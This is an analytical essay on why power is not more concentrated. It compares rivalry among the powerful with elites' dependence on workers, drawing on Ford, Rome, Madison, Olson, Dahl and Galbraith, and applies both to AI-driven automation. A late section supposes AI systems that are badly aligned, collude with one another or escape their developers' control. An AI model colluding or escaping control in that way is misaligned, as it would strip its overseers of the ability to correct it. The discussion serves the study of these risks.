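# Rival powers, needed workers and the concentration of power under automation

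## Two things that may restrain the powerful

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can settle matters of government, wealth or force in ways that others cannot reverse. Philosophers, historians and economists have long asked why power is not more concentrated than it is, and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the question. One answer is that powerful people face other powerful people who want different things and can stop them. Another is that the powerful cannot farm, fight or get rich without the work, taxes and obedience of ordinary people, and so have to give something in return. In most historical cases both were probably true, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

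### Why share anything?

In January 1914, the Ford Motor Company seems to have had no need to be generous. Its Model T held 96% of the market for cars at $600 or less. An untrained man could learn most jobs in the plant within minutes, and so many men queued at the gates for work at the existing wage that the line became a tourist sight. No worker acting alone could have forced Henry Ford to raise pay. Yet on 5 January the company announced that it would raise minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5 for workers who qualified, and shorten the day from nine hours to eight. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) puts the expected cost for the year at $10 million, or about half of projected profits.

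*Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), published by The Henry Ford museum, lists philanthropy, an inducement to accept faster assembly lines, and a way to reduce high labour turnover among the explanations people have offered for the policy. Philanthropy probably explains little. Ford told reporters that he did not believe in charity, and his minority shareholders, some of whom were willing to sue to protect their interests, raised no serious objection to the expense.

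Lower turnover saved the company money on training, but only enough to cover a small part of the programme's cost. In 1913 the company hired 50,448 men to keep an average workforce of 13,623. After the raise, annual turnover fell from 370% to 54% and daily absence from 10% to 2.5%, though a recession reached Detroit in the same months and may account for up to half of the fall in turnover. Because new men cost little to train, Raff and Summers calculate that lower turnover saved about 16 cents per worker per day in training, or some 6% of the programme's cost. The larger gain came from how people worked, and they estimate that productivity rose by 40 to 70%.

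Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, found it implausible that the higher wage simply paid for itself through extra effort and loyalty. He concluded that Ford shared its profits because its workers might act together. Work now flowed from one station to the next, so a slowdown at a few stations could hold up the rest. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, had led a six-day strike at the Detroit car maker Studebaker the previous June. The strike failed but showed that car workers could organise. Raff infers Ford's motive from the technology and the attitudes of the people involved, so it remains an interpretation.

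Ford's exclusions fit this explanation fairly well. Women did not qualify, and company officials said this was because women were not usually heads of families. The writer Robert Conot, whom Raff and Summers cite, argued instead that the company had no reason to include women because they did not work on the assembly line and did not jump from job to job.

Rulers have faced similar choices. The Roman historian Livy, writing more than four centuries after the events, tells how indebted plebeians (common citizens who supplied most of the army) refused to enlist in 495 BC while a Volscian army was on the march. The consul Servilius promised that no creditor could hold a man who wished to serve. The men enrolled and won the campaign, but the other consul then handed the debtors back to their creditors. The following year, after more promises and victories, the plebeians left the city for a hill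 three miles away and stayed until the Senate agreed to tribunes, new magistrates whom the plebeians would elect from among themselves. Foreign enemies made the Senate's need for soldiers urgent, but they had no interest in the plebeians' debts, and the plebeians won the concession by refusing to serve.

### Elites, checks and leverage

An elite consists of the people who control a state, an army or a large share of capital. Their power can be economic, which is control over what gets produced and who shares in it; political, which is the authority to make and enforce rules over a territory; or military, which is command of organised violence. The sociologist Michael Mann, whose scheme appears in the university notes *6 Sources of power*, adds ideological power, which rests on people's need for shared meaning. A person can hold one kind without the others. For example, Ford had a great deal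 of economic power in 1914 but did not command an army.

A check by rivalry restrains a powerful actor through other powerful actors that can resist or replace it, such as a competing firm, an opposition party, a neighbouring state or a general with his own troops. James Madison relied on this check in defending the United States Constitution. A check by dependence restrains a powerful actor because it needs the work, taxes or obedience of ordinary people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that AI could remove the check by dependence.

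Some cases are hard to classify as either rivalry or dependence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of what very rapid AI progress might bring, points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to help them administer the state and put down uprisings. These supporters can also abandon or overthrow them. A commander who might seize the palace is a rival, whereas a conscript who refuses to fire on a crowd has no hope of ruling but matters because the dictator depends on him.

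Leverage is what the powerful would lose if a group withheld its cooperation. The idea follows the sociologist Richard Emerson, who objected to treating power as something that a person simply has. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, placed it in the relation between two parties: the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. In his notation,

P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A can provide, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. This explains why Ford's workers had almost no leverage individually but a lot collectively. The company could replace any one of them with someone waiting at the gate, but it could not replace 13,000 people at once without stopping production.

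Suppose an elite produces 100 with its workers and could still produce 30 if they all withdrew. The 30 is its stand-alone output, and the workers' leverage is the remaining 70. If new machines raise the stand-alone output to 90 while the total stays at 100, leverage falls to 10, even though nobody has yet lost a job or taken a pay cut. What workers get also depends on whether they can coordinate and on how hard it is for the elite to repress them, meaning to force them to work or obey instead of making concessions. High leverage gives an elite a reason to secure workers' cooperation but does not guarantee that the elite will bargain for it.

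Emerson identified four ways in which an unequal relation can become more balanced. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one offers, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to value something the weaker one gives, such as status. Or the weaker parties can form a coalition, leaving the stronger one with nobody else to turn to.

Unions and mass walkouts work by coalition. Rivalry between employers gives workers an alternative, and a worker with two possible employers depends less on either, even if neither means to help. This may have contributed to Ford's labour problem. Detroit had other car makers, and turnover of 200% was common in the city, so a man who disliked the assembly line often had somewhere else to go. Competition among employers would then have been part of the reason why needing workers restrained Ford.

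### Four combinations

The two checks can be present or absent separately, which gives four combinations.

| | The elite needs these people's cooperation | The elite does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong rivals** | Rome, 494 BC: enemies threaten the city, and the Senate needs plebeian soldiers | Ford, 1932: General Motors competes for customers, and Ford has no work for the unemployed men at its gates |
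| **No strong rivals** | Ford, 1914: the company dominates the cheap-car market and needs a steady workforce | An imagined ruler with no rival state or faction, whose machines do the farming, policing and fighting |

The 1932 case was the opposite of the five-dollar day. On 7 March, in the depths of the Great Depression, at least 3,000 unemployed workers marched to Ford's River Rouge complex with 14 demands. Dearborn police and the company's security guards fired on them, and five marchers died. Ford's competitors wanted its customers and had no evident reason to support the marchers.

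The two Ford cases are not a controlled experiment, because the economy collapsed between 1914 and 1932, and organisers with Communist ties backed the march, which may have made the response harsher. Real cases are also more mixed than the table suggests. In 1914 Ford had no serious rival in cheap cars but competed with many other employers for workers, and in 1932 it still needed the men on its payroll. An elite may need engineers but not farmhands. The bottom right cell contains an imagined case because every ruler so far has needed at least some people to carry out orders.

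### Partial and full automation

Automation means using machines instead of people to do a task. A job usually consists of many tasks, so most automation is partial, and the people who remain do what the machines cannot.

Ford's factory shows that partial automation need not weaken workers as a group. In 1910 about two-thirds of its workforce were foremen or skilled mechanics, who filed and fitted parts by judgement. Single-purpose machines then replaced much of this skill. Raff describes one that drilled 45 holes in four sides of an engine block. Individual craftsmen lost their bargaining position because almost anyone could tend such a machine. But the company now had a great deal of capital that earned money only while the whole plant ran smoothly, so collective disruption cost it more than before.

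Full automation means that machines do every task, including supervision, repair and building more machines. The final step to full automation can matter more than all the steps before it. If a product requires ten tasks in sequence and machines do nine of them, the people who do the tenth can still halt production, and because they are few, they may find it easier to organise. They lose that leverage once a machine does the tenth task too. If machines could instead make up for a missing group of workers by producing more of something else, workers would lose leverage gradually. How much warning people would get depends partly on which case is closer to the real economy.

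AI has revived the question because it may be able to replace people in mental work generally, whereas earlier machines took over one narrow task at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. *Position* (March 2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, argues that governments that draw most of their revenue from AI capital would lose their incentive to look after citizens, much as some oil states have.

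### The points in dispute

That prediction and the more hopeful ones that compete with it depend on several independent claims. One is that powerful actors will continue to have rivals. Competitors can merge, collude or lose to a single winner, and rivalry restrains the powerful only while several strong actors remain. Today there are still many. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP. She also counts almost 6 billion people in countries without free and fair elections, so many rulers face foreign rivals but few effective ones at home.

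Even durable rivalry may not help outsiders. A lord who fears his neighbour might arm his peasants and reward them for fighting, or he might take more from them to pay for mercenaries. Madison's argument needs some reason to expect the first response more often than the second, or some institution that makes it more likely.

The argument from dependence also has a gap, because workers who can win higher pay may not be able to win rights. Ford's workers won more money, but on the company's terms. Ford called the extra pay profit sharing, committed to it for only a year, and employed about 150 inspectors who visited workers' homes and could withhold the money over drinking, gambling or untidiness. By contrast, the plebeians in Livy's account won an office that they filled themselves. If workers' leverage also explains the modern right to vote, elites should have conceded the vote where they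 most needed cooperation. However, competition between parties or fear of revolution could have produced many of the same reforms.

Rights may or may not last once the powerful no longer need the people who hold them. Servilius's promise to the debtors barely outlived the campaign. Laws, courts and parties may last much longer than one consul's word, because people come to rely on them and organise to defend them. States that live on oil income offer a partial test, since their governments need their citizens' work and taxes less.

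Automation could affect the two restraints, rival powers and the need for workers, by different amounts. If it removes the need for workers but leaves several rival firms and states, ordinary people's safety will depend on whether that rivalry protects them and on the rights they have already secured. If it also lets one actor pull far ahead, both restraints weaken. Spreading the technology widely would preserve more rivals, but it could also make dangerous capabilities impossible to monitor effectively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, holds that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

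## The case that rivals restrain one another

The argument from rivalry assumes that powerful people will take what they can get, so its defenders look for circumstances in which ambitious people obstruct one another. *The Federalist 10* (Madison, 1787), a newspaper essay urging New York to accept the draft United States Constitution, applied this argument to the citizens of a republic.

### Madison's obstacles to domination

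Madison defined a faction as any group, large or small, whose shared passion or interest sets it against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He thought free people would always form factions, most often over property, because creditors and debtors, or landowners and manufacturers, want different laws. Abolishing liberty would end this, but he called that cure worse than the disease. Nor could anyone rely on wise statesmen to settle the quarrels, since such men would not always be in office. A constitution therefore had to limit the damage factions could do.

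Madison worried less about a minority faction, because the majority could outvote it. A majority faction could use the government to oppress everyone else, but he thought this would be harder in a large country. A large country contains more interests, so most citizens are less likely to want the same unjust thing. If they do want it, they will find it harder to learn how numerous they are and to "act in unison with each other". People with a dishonest aim also have to trust one another, which gets harder as the plot needs more people.

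His examples of such projects were paper money, the abolition of debts and an equal division of property. He was thinking at least partly of protecting property owners from the many, which is the reverse of protecting ordinary people from an elite. But the reasoning applies to any group that might dominate the rest, and Madison (1788) applied it to the government in *The Federalist 51*.

Madison argued in Federalist No. 51 that each branch needs the means to resist the others, and that its members need a personal motive to do so. The means include independence in appointments and pay. If the legislature controlled judges' salaries, the judges would be independent in name only. The motive is ambition, since a president who wants to keep his authority will resist a legislature that tries to take it, whether or not he cares about liberty. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest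 branch of any republic, so he wanted to divide it into separate chambers and strengthen the executive. The states and the federal government would also control each other.

Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul" on government and treated rivalry among offices as an extra precaution. But he meant officials' dependence on votes, which differs from a ruler's need for workers or soldiers. An official who loses an election may refuse to leave, and the voters then need somebody with enough power to remove him.

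### How the threat works

The same reasoning applies to states, armies and firms, where no constitution assigns the roles. Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. The strongest begins to arm for a war of conquest, and the other two notice. Each would lose its independence if the strongest won, and whichever survived the first attack would face the strongest alone. So they ally, and the strongest faces a combined strength of 60. If its leaders can foresee this, they do not attempt the conquest.

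When deterrence works, observers may see only a strong power leaving its neighbours alone. That makes the theory hard to test, because a power with no wish to conquer anyone would behave the same way.

Now let the strengths be 55, 25 and 20. The two weaker powers have only 45 between them, so the strongest can win even if both of them fight, and deterrence fails. On the simple assumption that the larger side always wins, a power with a share *s* of all strength faces 1 − *s*, and the others can stop it only if

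*s* < 1 − *s*, that is, *s* < 1/2.

The number of rivals does not affect this. A power with 55 faces a total of 45 whether two rivals hold it or twenty do, although twenty would find it harder to act together.

In practice, the others may be unable to restrain the strongest power even when it holds well under half of the total strength. Suppose it has 40 out of 100. If a coalition of the others loses a third of its 60 to distance, delay or mistrust, it has only 40 left and no longer outweighs the strongest power. If the strongest had 45, the coalition would lose its advantage after losing only about 18% of its strength. But war also weakens the winner, and a weaker rival can sometimes deter a stronger one by making the losses from winning greater than the gains. A power with 55 that expected to lose 30 in winning might well decide not to attack.

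The strongest power could also try to win over the weakest by offering it a share of the third power's strength. In the first example they would have 65 between them, against 35. If they split the loser's strength evenly, they would end up with 57.5 and 42.5, and the weaker partner would face a neighbour with more than half of all strength and have nobody left to join. To end up equal, it would need 25 of the 35. The strongest could promise that, but no third power would remain to make it keep its word. A far-sighted leader of the weakest power would therefore side with the middle power, even if he preferred the strongest. A frightened or short-sighted leader might accept the offer.

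### What rivals need in order to resist

For deterrence to work, the rivals must be comparable in strength, want different outcomes, notice a bid for dominance early enough to respond, and be able to join forces against it.

People with the same motive can want different outcomes. Two generals who both want to be president are rivals because they share that motive. In December 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguished between actors that share a motive and actors that act as one. Madison had similarly distinguished a common motive from the ability to act in unison. Ten firms that all want profit share a motive, but each gains by taking customers from the other nine. They act as one only if they merge or agree to stop competing. So the fact that powerful people all want money and influence does not show that they will act together.

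The others also need to see the bid early enough. In the first example, if the other two powers stood still, the strongest would have to grow from 40 to 60 to match them combined. That would take about eight years at 5% a year, ample time to form an alliance, but only seven months if its strength doubled every year. Secrecy shortens the warning further, and a plot inside a palace or a laboratory is harder to spot than an army on the border.

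Madison counted on the difficulty of uniting to stop a majority from oppressing others, but people who resist a would-be tyrant have to unite too. He answered that a majority in a large republic could seldom unite except around justice and the general good, so the difficulty would mainly hinder bad causes. He gave little reason to believe this apart from his remark about distrust among the dishonest.

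A stronger reason to think that rivals can combine is that there are usually few of them. Olson (1993) pointed out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that small groups can organise where very large ones cannot. In a society of a million, a typical person gets about a millionth of any shared gain but bears the whole burden of their own contribution to it. If three leaders face a common threat, each gets a large share of the benefit of resisting it and can tell whether the other two are helping. Unfortunately, small numbers would also help them collude against everyone else.

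### When no leader can win

Olson, an economist, used this reasoning to explain where democracy comes from. He began with the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. They taxed heavily and kept much of the money. But one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to a roving bandit called White Wolf. Olson's explanation was that a bandit who settles down and monopolises theft has a reason to leave his victims something. They would stop producing if he took everything, so he collects more by taking a regular share and protecting them from other thieves, which leads them to produce more.

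The settled bandit holds back because he needs people to produce what he taxes, so even in Olson's theory, some of the restraint comes from dependence rather than rivalry. But dependence gives people only limited protection. An autocrat will keep raising taxes until a further rise would reduce his revenue. In Olson's example, that point comes at a tax rate of one-third. The last dollar of tax then reduces national income by three dollars, of which the autocrat would have received one, so he just breaks even. A ruling majority that also earned a third of the nation's income in the market would lose two of those three dollars to collect the same dollar of tax, and would therefore choose a lower rate. Groups outside the ruler's circle thus have a good deal to lose when one leader takes over.

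Olson thought an autocrat's subjects were unlikely to remove him, because each would bear the full risk of rebelling for a tiny share of the benefit. Resolute autocrats from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, he observed, had survived while inflicting enormous suffering. People who do overthrow an autocrat usually take his place, because the position is so profitable. Olson concluded that democracy is most likely to emerge spontaneously when none of the victors can overpower the rest, so they share power for lack of a better option.

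Olson's main case is England. The civil wars of the seventeenth century produced no lasting winner, and after Oliver Cromwell nobody was strong enough to defeat all the others. The restored Stuart kings might have managed it, but their mistakes united almost all the Protestant and political groups, which were normally hostile to one another, against them. After the Stuarts' defeat, which he dates to 1689, no victorious group could impose its will on the others, and none wanted to give that power to the new monarchs, William and Mary. The groups settled on a Parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect themselves from one another.

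This case shows most of the mechanism. The kings' opponents saw what they stood to lose and combined despite their differences. But the Stuarts did not hold back in anticipation of this, so England's rivals defeated a bid for dominance without having deterred it. The case also shows how a temporary alliance can produce lasting rules, because each group wanted protection in case one of its recent allies became too strong.

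Olson added that if each leader can rule a separate territory, a balance of power may produce several small autocracies instead of a democracy. Power sharing becomes attractive when the rival groups live mixed together, or when separate territories would be too small to survive. The thirteen American colonies fit the argument less neatly than England does. They differed over religion and slavery, and none could control the others, but they also inherited British institutions and had some experience of governing themselves.

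That overlap weakens the evidence as a whole. Olson acknowledged that few countries had moved from autocracy to democracy entirely by themselves, and that most English-speaking democracies owed so much to Britain that they hardly count as separate tests. By democracy he meant competitive elections, social pluralism and the absence of autocracy, and he largely set aside the later spread of the vote.

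His theory also implies that unsettled rivalry can do harm. An autocrat who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its value. Wars that leave borders uncertain have the same effect, because a ruler has little reason to look after land he may soon lose. Rivals who can threaten a ruler but cannot force him to share power may therefore lead him to plunder like White Wolf rather than tax steadily like Feng.

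### Opposition and the right to take part

Olson thought his theory supported earlier political scientists, including Robert Dahl, who had traced democracy to the dispersal of resources. In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl asked what leads a government that bans its opponents to let them compete in free and fair elections. Such a government has to weigh what it could lose by tolerating its opponents, who may take its power and privileges, against what suppressing them would involve, including the force it would need and the backlash it might provoke. It is more likely to allow opposition when suppression would be worse for it. Opponents who could not conquer the government may therefore still be allowed to compete if they would be hard enough to suppress.

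Dahl distinguished this kind of competition, which he called public contestation, from inclusiveness, the proportion of people who may take part. By the end of the eighteenth century, Britain had a highly developed system of contestation, but only a tiny fraction of the population was fully included. Dahl called such a regime a competitive oligarchy. The Soviet Union was close to the opposite, with universal suffrage but almost no permitted opposition. When Dahl was writing, Switzerland had one of the most competitive political systems in the world but still excluded women from national elections.

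Dahl valued contestation even where few people could vote. He thought a country with a narrow franchise and a tolerant government would offer more room for opposition than one where everybody votes and the government represses all dissent. But he treated contestation and participation as separate dimensions, and the argument from rivalry explains the first. It gives members of an elite a reason to accept courts, elections and opposition among themselves. Competition was well established in Britain long before the franchise expanded in 1867 and 1884, so something further has to explain those expansions.

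Countries that combined both features were also fairly rare. Of the 140 nominally independent countries in 1969, Dahl counted about two dozen that were highly inclusive and highly competitive, which he called polyarchies, and perhaps another dozen that came close.

### Power on the other side of the market

Competition restrains businesses. A textile manufacturer who charges too much loses customers to one who charges less, and an employer who pays too little loses workers. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that by the middle of the twentieth century, competition had stopped restraining firms in much of American industry. In many markets, a few giant firms dominated and had tacitly agreed not to compete on price. Most economists who studied these markets concluded that nothing effectively restrained the firms any more.

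*The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints Galbraith's argument, from his 1952 book *American Capitalism*, that a new restraint on powerful firms had developed on the opposite side of the market. Large retail chains bargained with the large producers of consumer goods, farmers formed purchasing cooperatives, and workers formed unions. He called this countervailing power and claimed that it tends to generate itself, because people who deal with a firm that has market power need protection from it and can win a share of its extra profits if they organise.

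Unions were Galbraith's clearest example. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith argued that the steel companies' own power eventually brought the steelworkers' union into being. As evidence, he noted that the strongest unions were generally in industries with strong corporations, such as cars, steel and rubber, while unions were weaker in textiles, shoemaking and small shops. Agriculture had no significant union, but farm workers had persistently tried to organise in California, where large farmers had considerable power over their labour.

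The pattern fits Galbraith's theory, but it has other possible explanations. Strong corporations often run large plants, which may be easier to unionise than scattered shops. Galbraith also said that no single cause could explain trade unions. In his view, those in coal mining and clothing arose instead to steady prices and markets that weak employers could not manage.

His unions also combine the two checks. A steelworkers' union is a powerful organisation that can restrain a steel company, but its power comes from the company's need for its members' labour. The retail chain bargaining with a food producer is a purer case of rivalry, since the chain's leverage comes from its purchases rather than from ordinary people's labour.

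In a later note on the chapter, Galbraith admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". He had always allowed that countervailing power sometimes fails to appear. *Galbraith and Economic Power*, a study of how his views changed, describes how he turned to other restraints in later books: the scientists and educated managers inside large firms in *The New Industrial State*, and the government in *The Affluent Society* and *Economics and the Public Purpose*. He evidently came to doubt that opposing bargainers would be enough.

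### Leaving for a rival

Rivals can restrain a ruler or an employer by giving people somewhere else to go, without fighting or forming an alliance. This second route, exit, avoids the problem Olson saw in mass rebellion, because a merchant who moves his money abroad can benefit whether or not others do the same.

Olson observed that capital often flees from dictatorships to stable democracies, even when it is scarce in the dictatorships and so plentiful in the democracies that it earns only modest returns there. Owners accept lower returns because they expect the democracies to respect their property. He also cited the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who found that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland enclosed by deserts, mountains or sea. Defeated tribes there had nowhere to flee, and autocratic states replaced government by consent sooner than elsewhere. This suggests that the strong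 had been restrained where people could leave, although the same barriers also made a territory easier to defend, which Olson thought mattered too.

The option to leave protects some people much more than others. Galbraith pointed out that a customer who thought a steel mill was overcharging him could buy from another mill or do without steel. A worker who thought the mill was underpaying him normally could not move and needed the work, so the mills' competition for customers did little for him.

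Even for people who can move, the protection exit gives depends on both rivalry and the need for workers, as it may have for Ford's workers in Detroit. Suppose a peasant produces 100 a year and her lord leaves her 30. If a neighbouring lord offers her 40, the first must match the offer or lose the 70 he takes from her. If neither lord needed her work, they could be rivals and still offer her nothing. The lords could also agree to return each other's runaways, which would put her back at 30. Exit may protect the owners of capital long after it stops protecting anyone else, because money is usually easier to move than a family.

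### One AI project or several

Some people who work on AI safety apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They fear that one project will reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In terms of the earlier example, that project's share of all strength would jump past half before anyone could respond.

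Their objection holds even if the project's leaders are good and treat everyone else kindly, because everyone else would still live at the project's mercy, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. They also expect such a position to change the people who hold it. Most people behave tolerably well partly because they depend on others of similar power who can push back, and someone who no longer needs anybody's goodwill loses that pressure. The project would also attract people who want power over others, since it might come to control the world.

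With several projects, none could dictate to the others, and outsiders would have some choice about which to deal with. A single project could offer a similar choice by licensing its model to many companies, but it could also withdraw the licences. People who make this case accept that having more projects makes it harder to agree on safety standards, and that competition can push each project to take risks that all would prefer to avoid. Power would still be very concentrated with two or three projects, and they might collude.

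Rivalry might also protect people from the AI systems themselves. Suppose each system has an independent 80% chance of being well aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. A single system carries a 20% risk of a bad outcome. With three, the chance that at least one is well aligned rises to 99%, but the chance that at least one is badly aligned rises to 49%. Whether three are safer than one depends on whether the good systems can contain any bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently, but systems built in similar ways may well fail together. Systems with unrelated designs would probably also find it harder to collude.

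If AI systems opposed one another, people might matter despite being much weaker than the machines. If two opposed systems had strengths of 48 and 47 and humanity had 5, human support would decide which side won. If the strengths were 60, 35 and 5, human support would not change the outcome. If the two systems joined forces, people would face a combined strength of 95.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and designing checks and balances among all four. They argue that these systems now exercise power in ways that the law for tools and products does not capture, but they do not claim that the systems are persons.

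The proposal seems to fall short of Madison's conditions. He wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own, with as little say as possible over who served in the others or what they earned. A company that trains an AI system, pays for its computers and can switch it off has far more control over the system than Madison wanted one branch to have over another. Such a system adds to the company's power instead of acting as a separate check on it. If the system escaped the company's control, it might become a real rival, but the other three actors would then have to be strong enough to restrain it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it requires a system of government that can already distribute power.

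## The case that the powerful are restrained by needing workers

Even without rivals, an employer needs workers, and a king needs people to farm and fight. Several writers on AI think that ordinary people owe much of what they have, including wages, schools and the vote, to being needed in this way. These writers expect machines to end that need.

### Control by choice and control by need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) attributes how well economies and governments serve people to two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Implicit control exists because firms, governments and armies depend on human labour and thought, so they start to fail if they treat people badly enough, whether or not anyone protests.

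Their example is a coffee drinker in a rich city. She can count on finding a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn something by supplying it, and she can pay for it mainly because she does useful work herself. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI systems did the work, that money would by default stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Her purchases are an explicit form of control, but they depend on the implicit control she has because her work is needed.

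Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. A government that depends on taxes from skilled work has a reason to keep people educated and productive. A government that abuses its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup by the army, or an army that won't stop someone else's coup. Judges and clerks can soften a harsh law when they apply it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these everyday needs may matter more than elections, which are a more visible form of control.

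If AI generated a government's revenue, monitored public spaces and processed the paperwork, elections could continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring or restricting them. People might stay comfortable, perhaps through shares or state benefits, while having less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could occur without anyone planning it. In this account, rivalry speeds up the process because companies and states that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not.

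AI systems may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. If so, their owners would lose control along with everyone else. This would differ from a concentration of power in human hands, though the early stages of both could look much the same.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would protect people from another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can now survive without a job, but they depend on a government that needs little from them, which in Emerson's terms gives the government power over them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes redistribution will be enough. It does not prove that institutions would fail to check each other, because the paper's premise is that their influence on one another can either help or harm people.

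The central claim is hard to test. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has seen a large society that could run without people, so there is nothing to compare existing societies with. States that depend on oil revenue come closest, but even they need people to pump the oil and guard it.

### Reasons to invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by asking what powerful organisations get from people. People provide a return, usually in taxes or profits. A state that taxes its people collects more when they produce more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Organisations also care about people who can affect their hold on power, through votes or a credible threat to the regime.

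Companies respond to the same incentives. Technology firms in Silicon Valley have offered engineers stock options, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service does little for revenue, but it may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor. As in Detroit in 1914, rivalry is part of the reason, since a firm would probably offer fewer benefits if its engineers had no other possible employer.

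Drago and Laine expect the return on investing in people to disappear once AI can do their jobs more cheaply. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources such as oil to do badly by their citizens. A common objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but a state with no use for educated workers has less reason to pay for one. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies came to supply a much larger share, governments would depend less on taxing wages.

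The remaining reason is people's influence over who holds power. Retired people do little paid work, but parties in democracies still compete for their votes. If votes can protect pensioners, they might protect everyone else after automation. However, today's pensioners live among workers who have leverage and hope to retire one day, so the pensioners' position may not show what votes can do alone.

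The powerful may also need something as a group that none of them will pay for alone. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, notes that spending on education may take decades to pay off and that the gains spread across the whole economy. A single factory owner therefore gets little from paying for a school, even if all factory owners need literate workers. Someone has to act on behalf of them all, usually a state.

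Drago and Laine accept that laws and cultures can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they think the incentives tend to win. *The Intelligence Curse* illustrates this with ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of chariot warriors had bronze arms, and they dominated both the battlefield and society. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry displaced the chariots, power spread, and economic inequality fell. This change depended on rivalry as well as on rulers' need for soldiers, because a ruler with no enemies could have left ordinary men unarmed even after iron made them worth arming.

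Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares this worry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. He fears that if citizens lose this economic leverage, a few very rich people could control government policy and the implicit bargain behind democracy might stop working. He worries that this has already begun.

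Amodei's evidence is mostly about wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI making some individuals worth trillions. But these figures don't measure whether everyone else is also losing the means to push back, which on Amodei's own argument would make great fortunes more dangerous. Rockefeller grew rich in an economy that needed enormous numbers of workers.

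Amodei also tells billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". That warning makes sense only if ordinary people keep some power over the rich, through votes or unrest, while AI takes over their work. He may have an earlier stage of automation in mind, since he describes his proposals, including taxes, as ways to buy time.

### What a withdrawal would cost

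Workers' leverage and the cost of repressing them both limit what they can win. An elite that produces 100 with its workers and 20 without them would give up to 80 to keep them working, unless forcing them to work cost less. The cost of repression includes the wages of guards and informers, and the output lost because people work badly under threat. If repression costs 25, the elite will not concede more than 25, however much it needs the work.

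In general, if *Y* is output with workers, *S* is stand-alone output and *R* is the cost of repression, then

most the elite will concede = the smaller of *Y* − *S* and *R*.

| Output with workers | Stand-alone output | Loss if workers withdraw | Cost of repression | Most the elite will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
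| 100 | 95 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

When repression costs 25, machines can raise stand-alone output from 20 to 75 without changing the most the elite would concede. Beyond 75, each additional unit of stand-alone output lowers that limit by one unit, so at 95 the limit is 5. Workers might therefore keep their bargaining position through years of automation, then lose it quickly. They could also lose it without any automation of their work. If better surveillance cut the cost of repression from 25 to 10, the limit would drop to 10 even though the elite still needed workers as much as before.

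Economic growth complicates this, because workers could lose most of their relative importance and still bargain for more than before. Suppose machines raised output to 1,000 with workers and 900 without them. Workers would then account for a tenth of output instead of four-fifths, but the elite would lose 100 if workers withdrew their labor, rather than the original 80.

These limits are the most an elite would give up, and workers often get much less. A family with no savings cannot hold out for long, and an employer who knows this can wait. People do better if they can support themselves. Suppose the workers could produce 15 on their own land. They would reject any offer below 15, so once the elite would concede only 5, the two sides would have no reason to deal with each other. The workers could then live on their 15, but only while they kept the land, which the elite might want for something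 else.

### Why need did not bring democracy sooner

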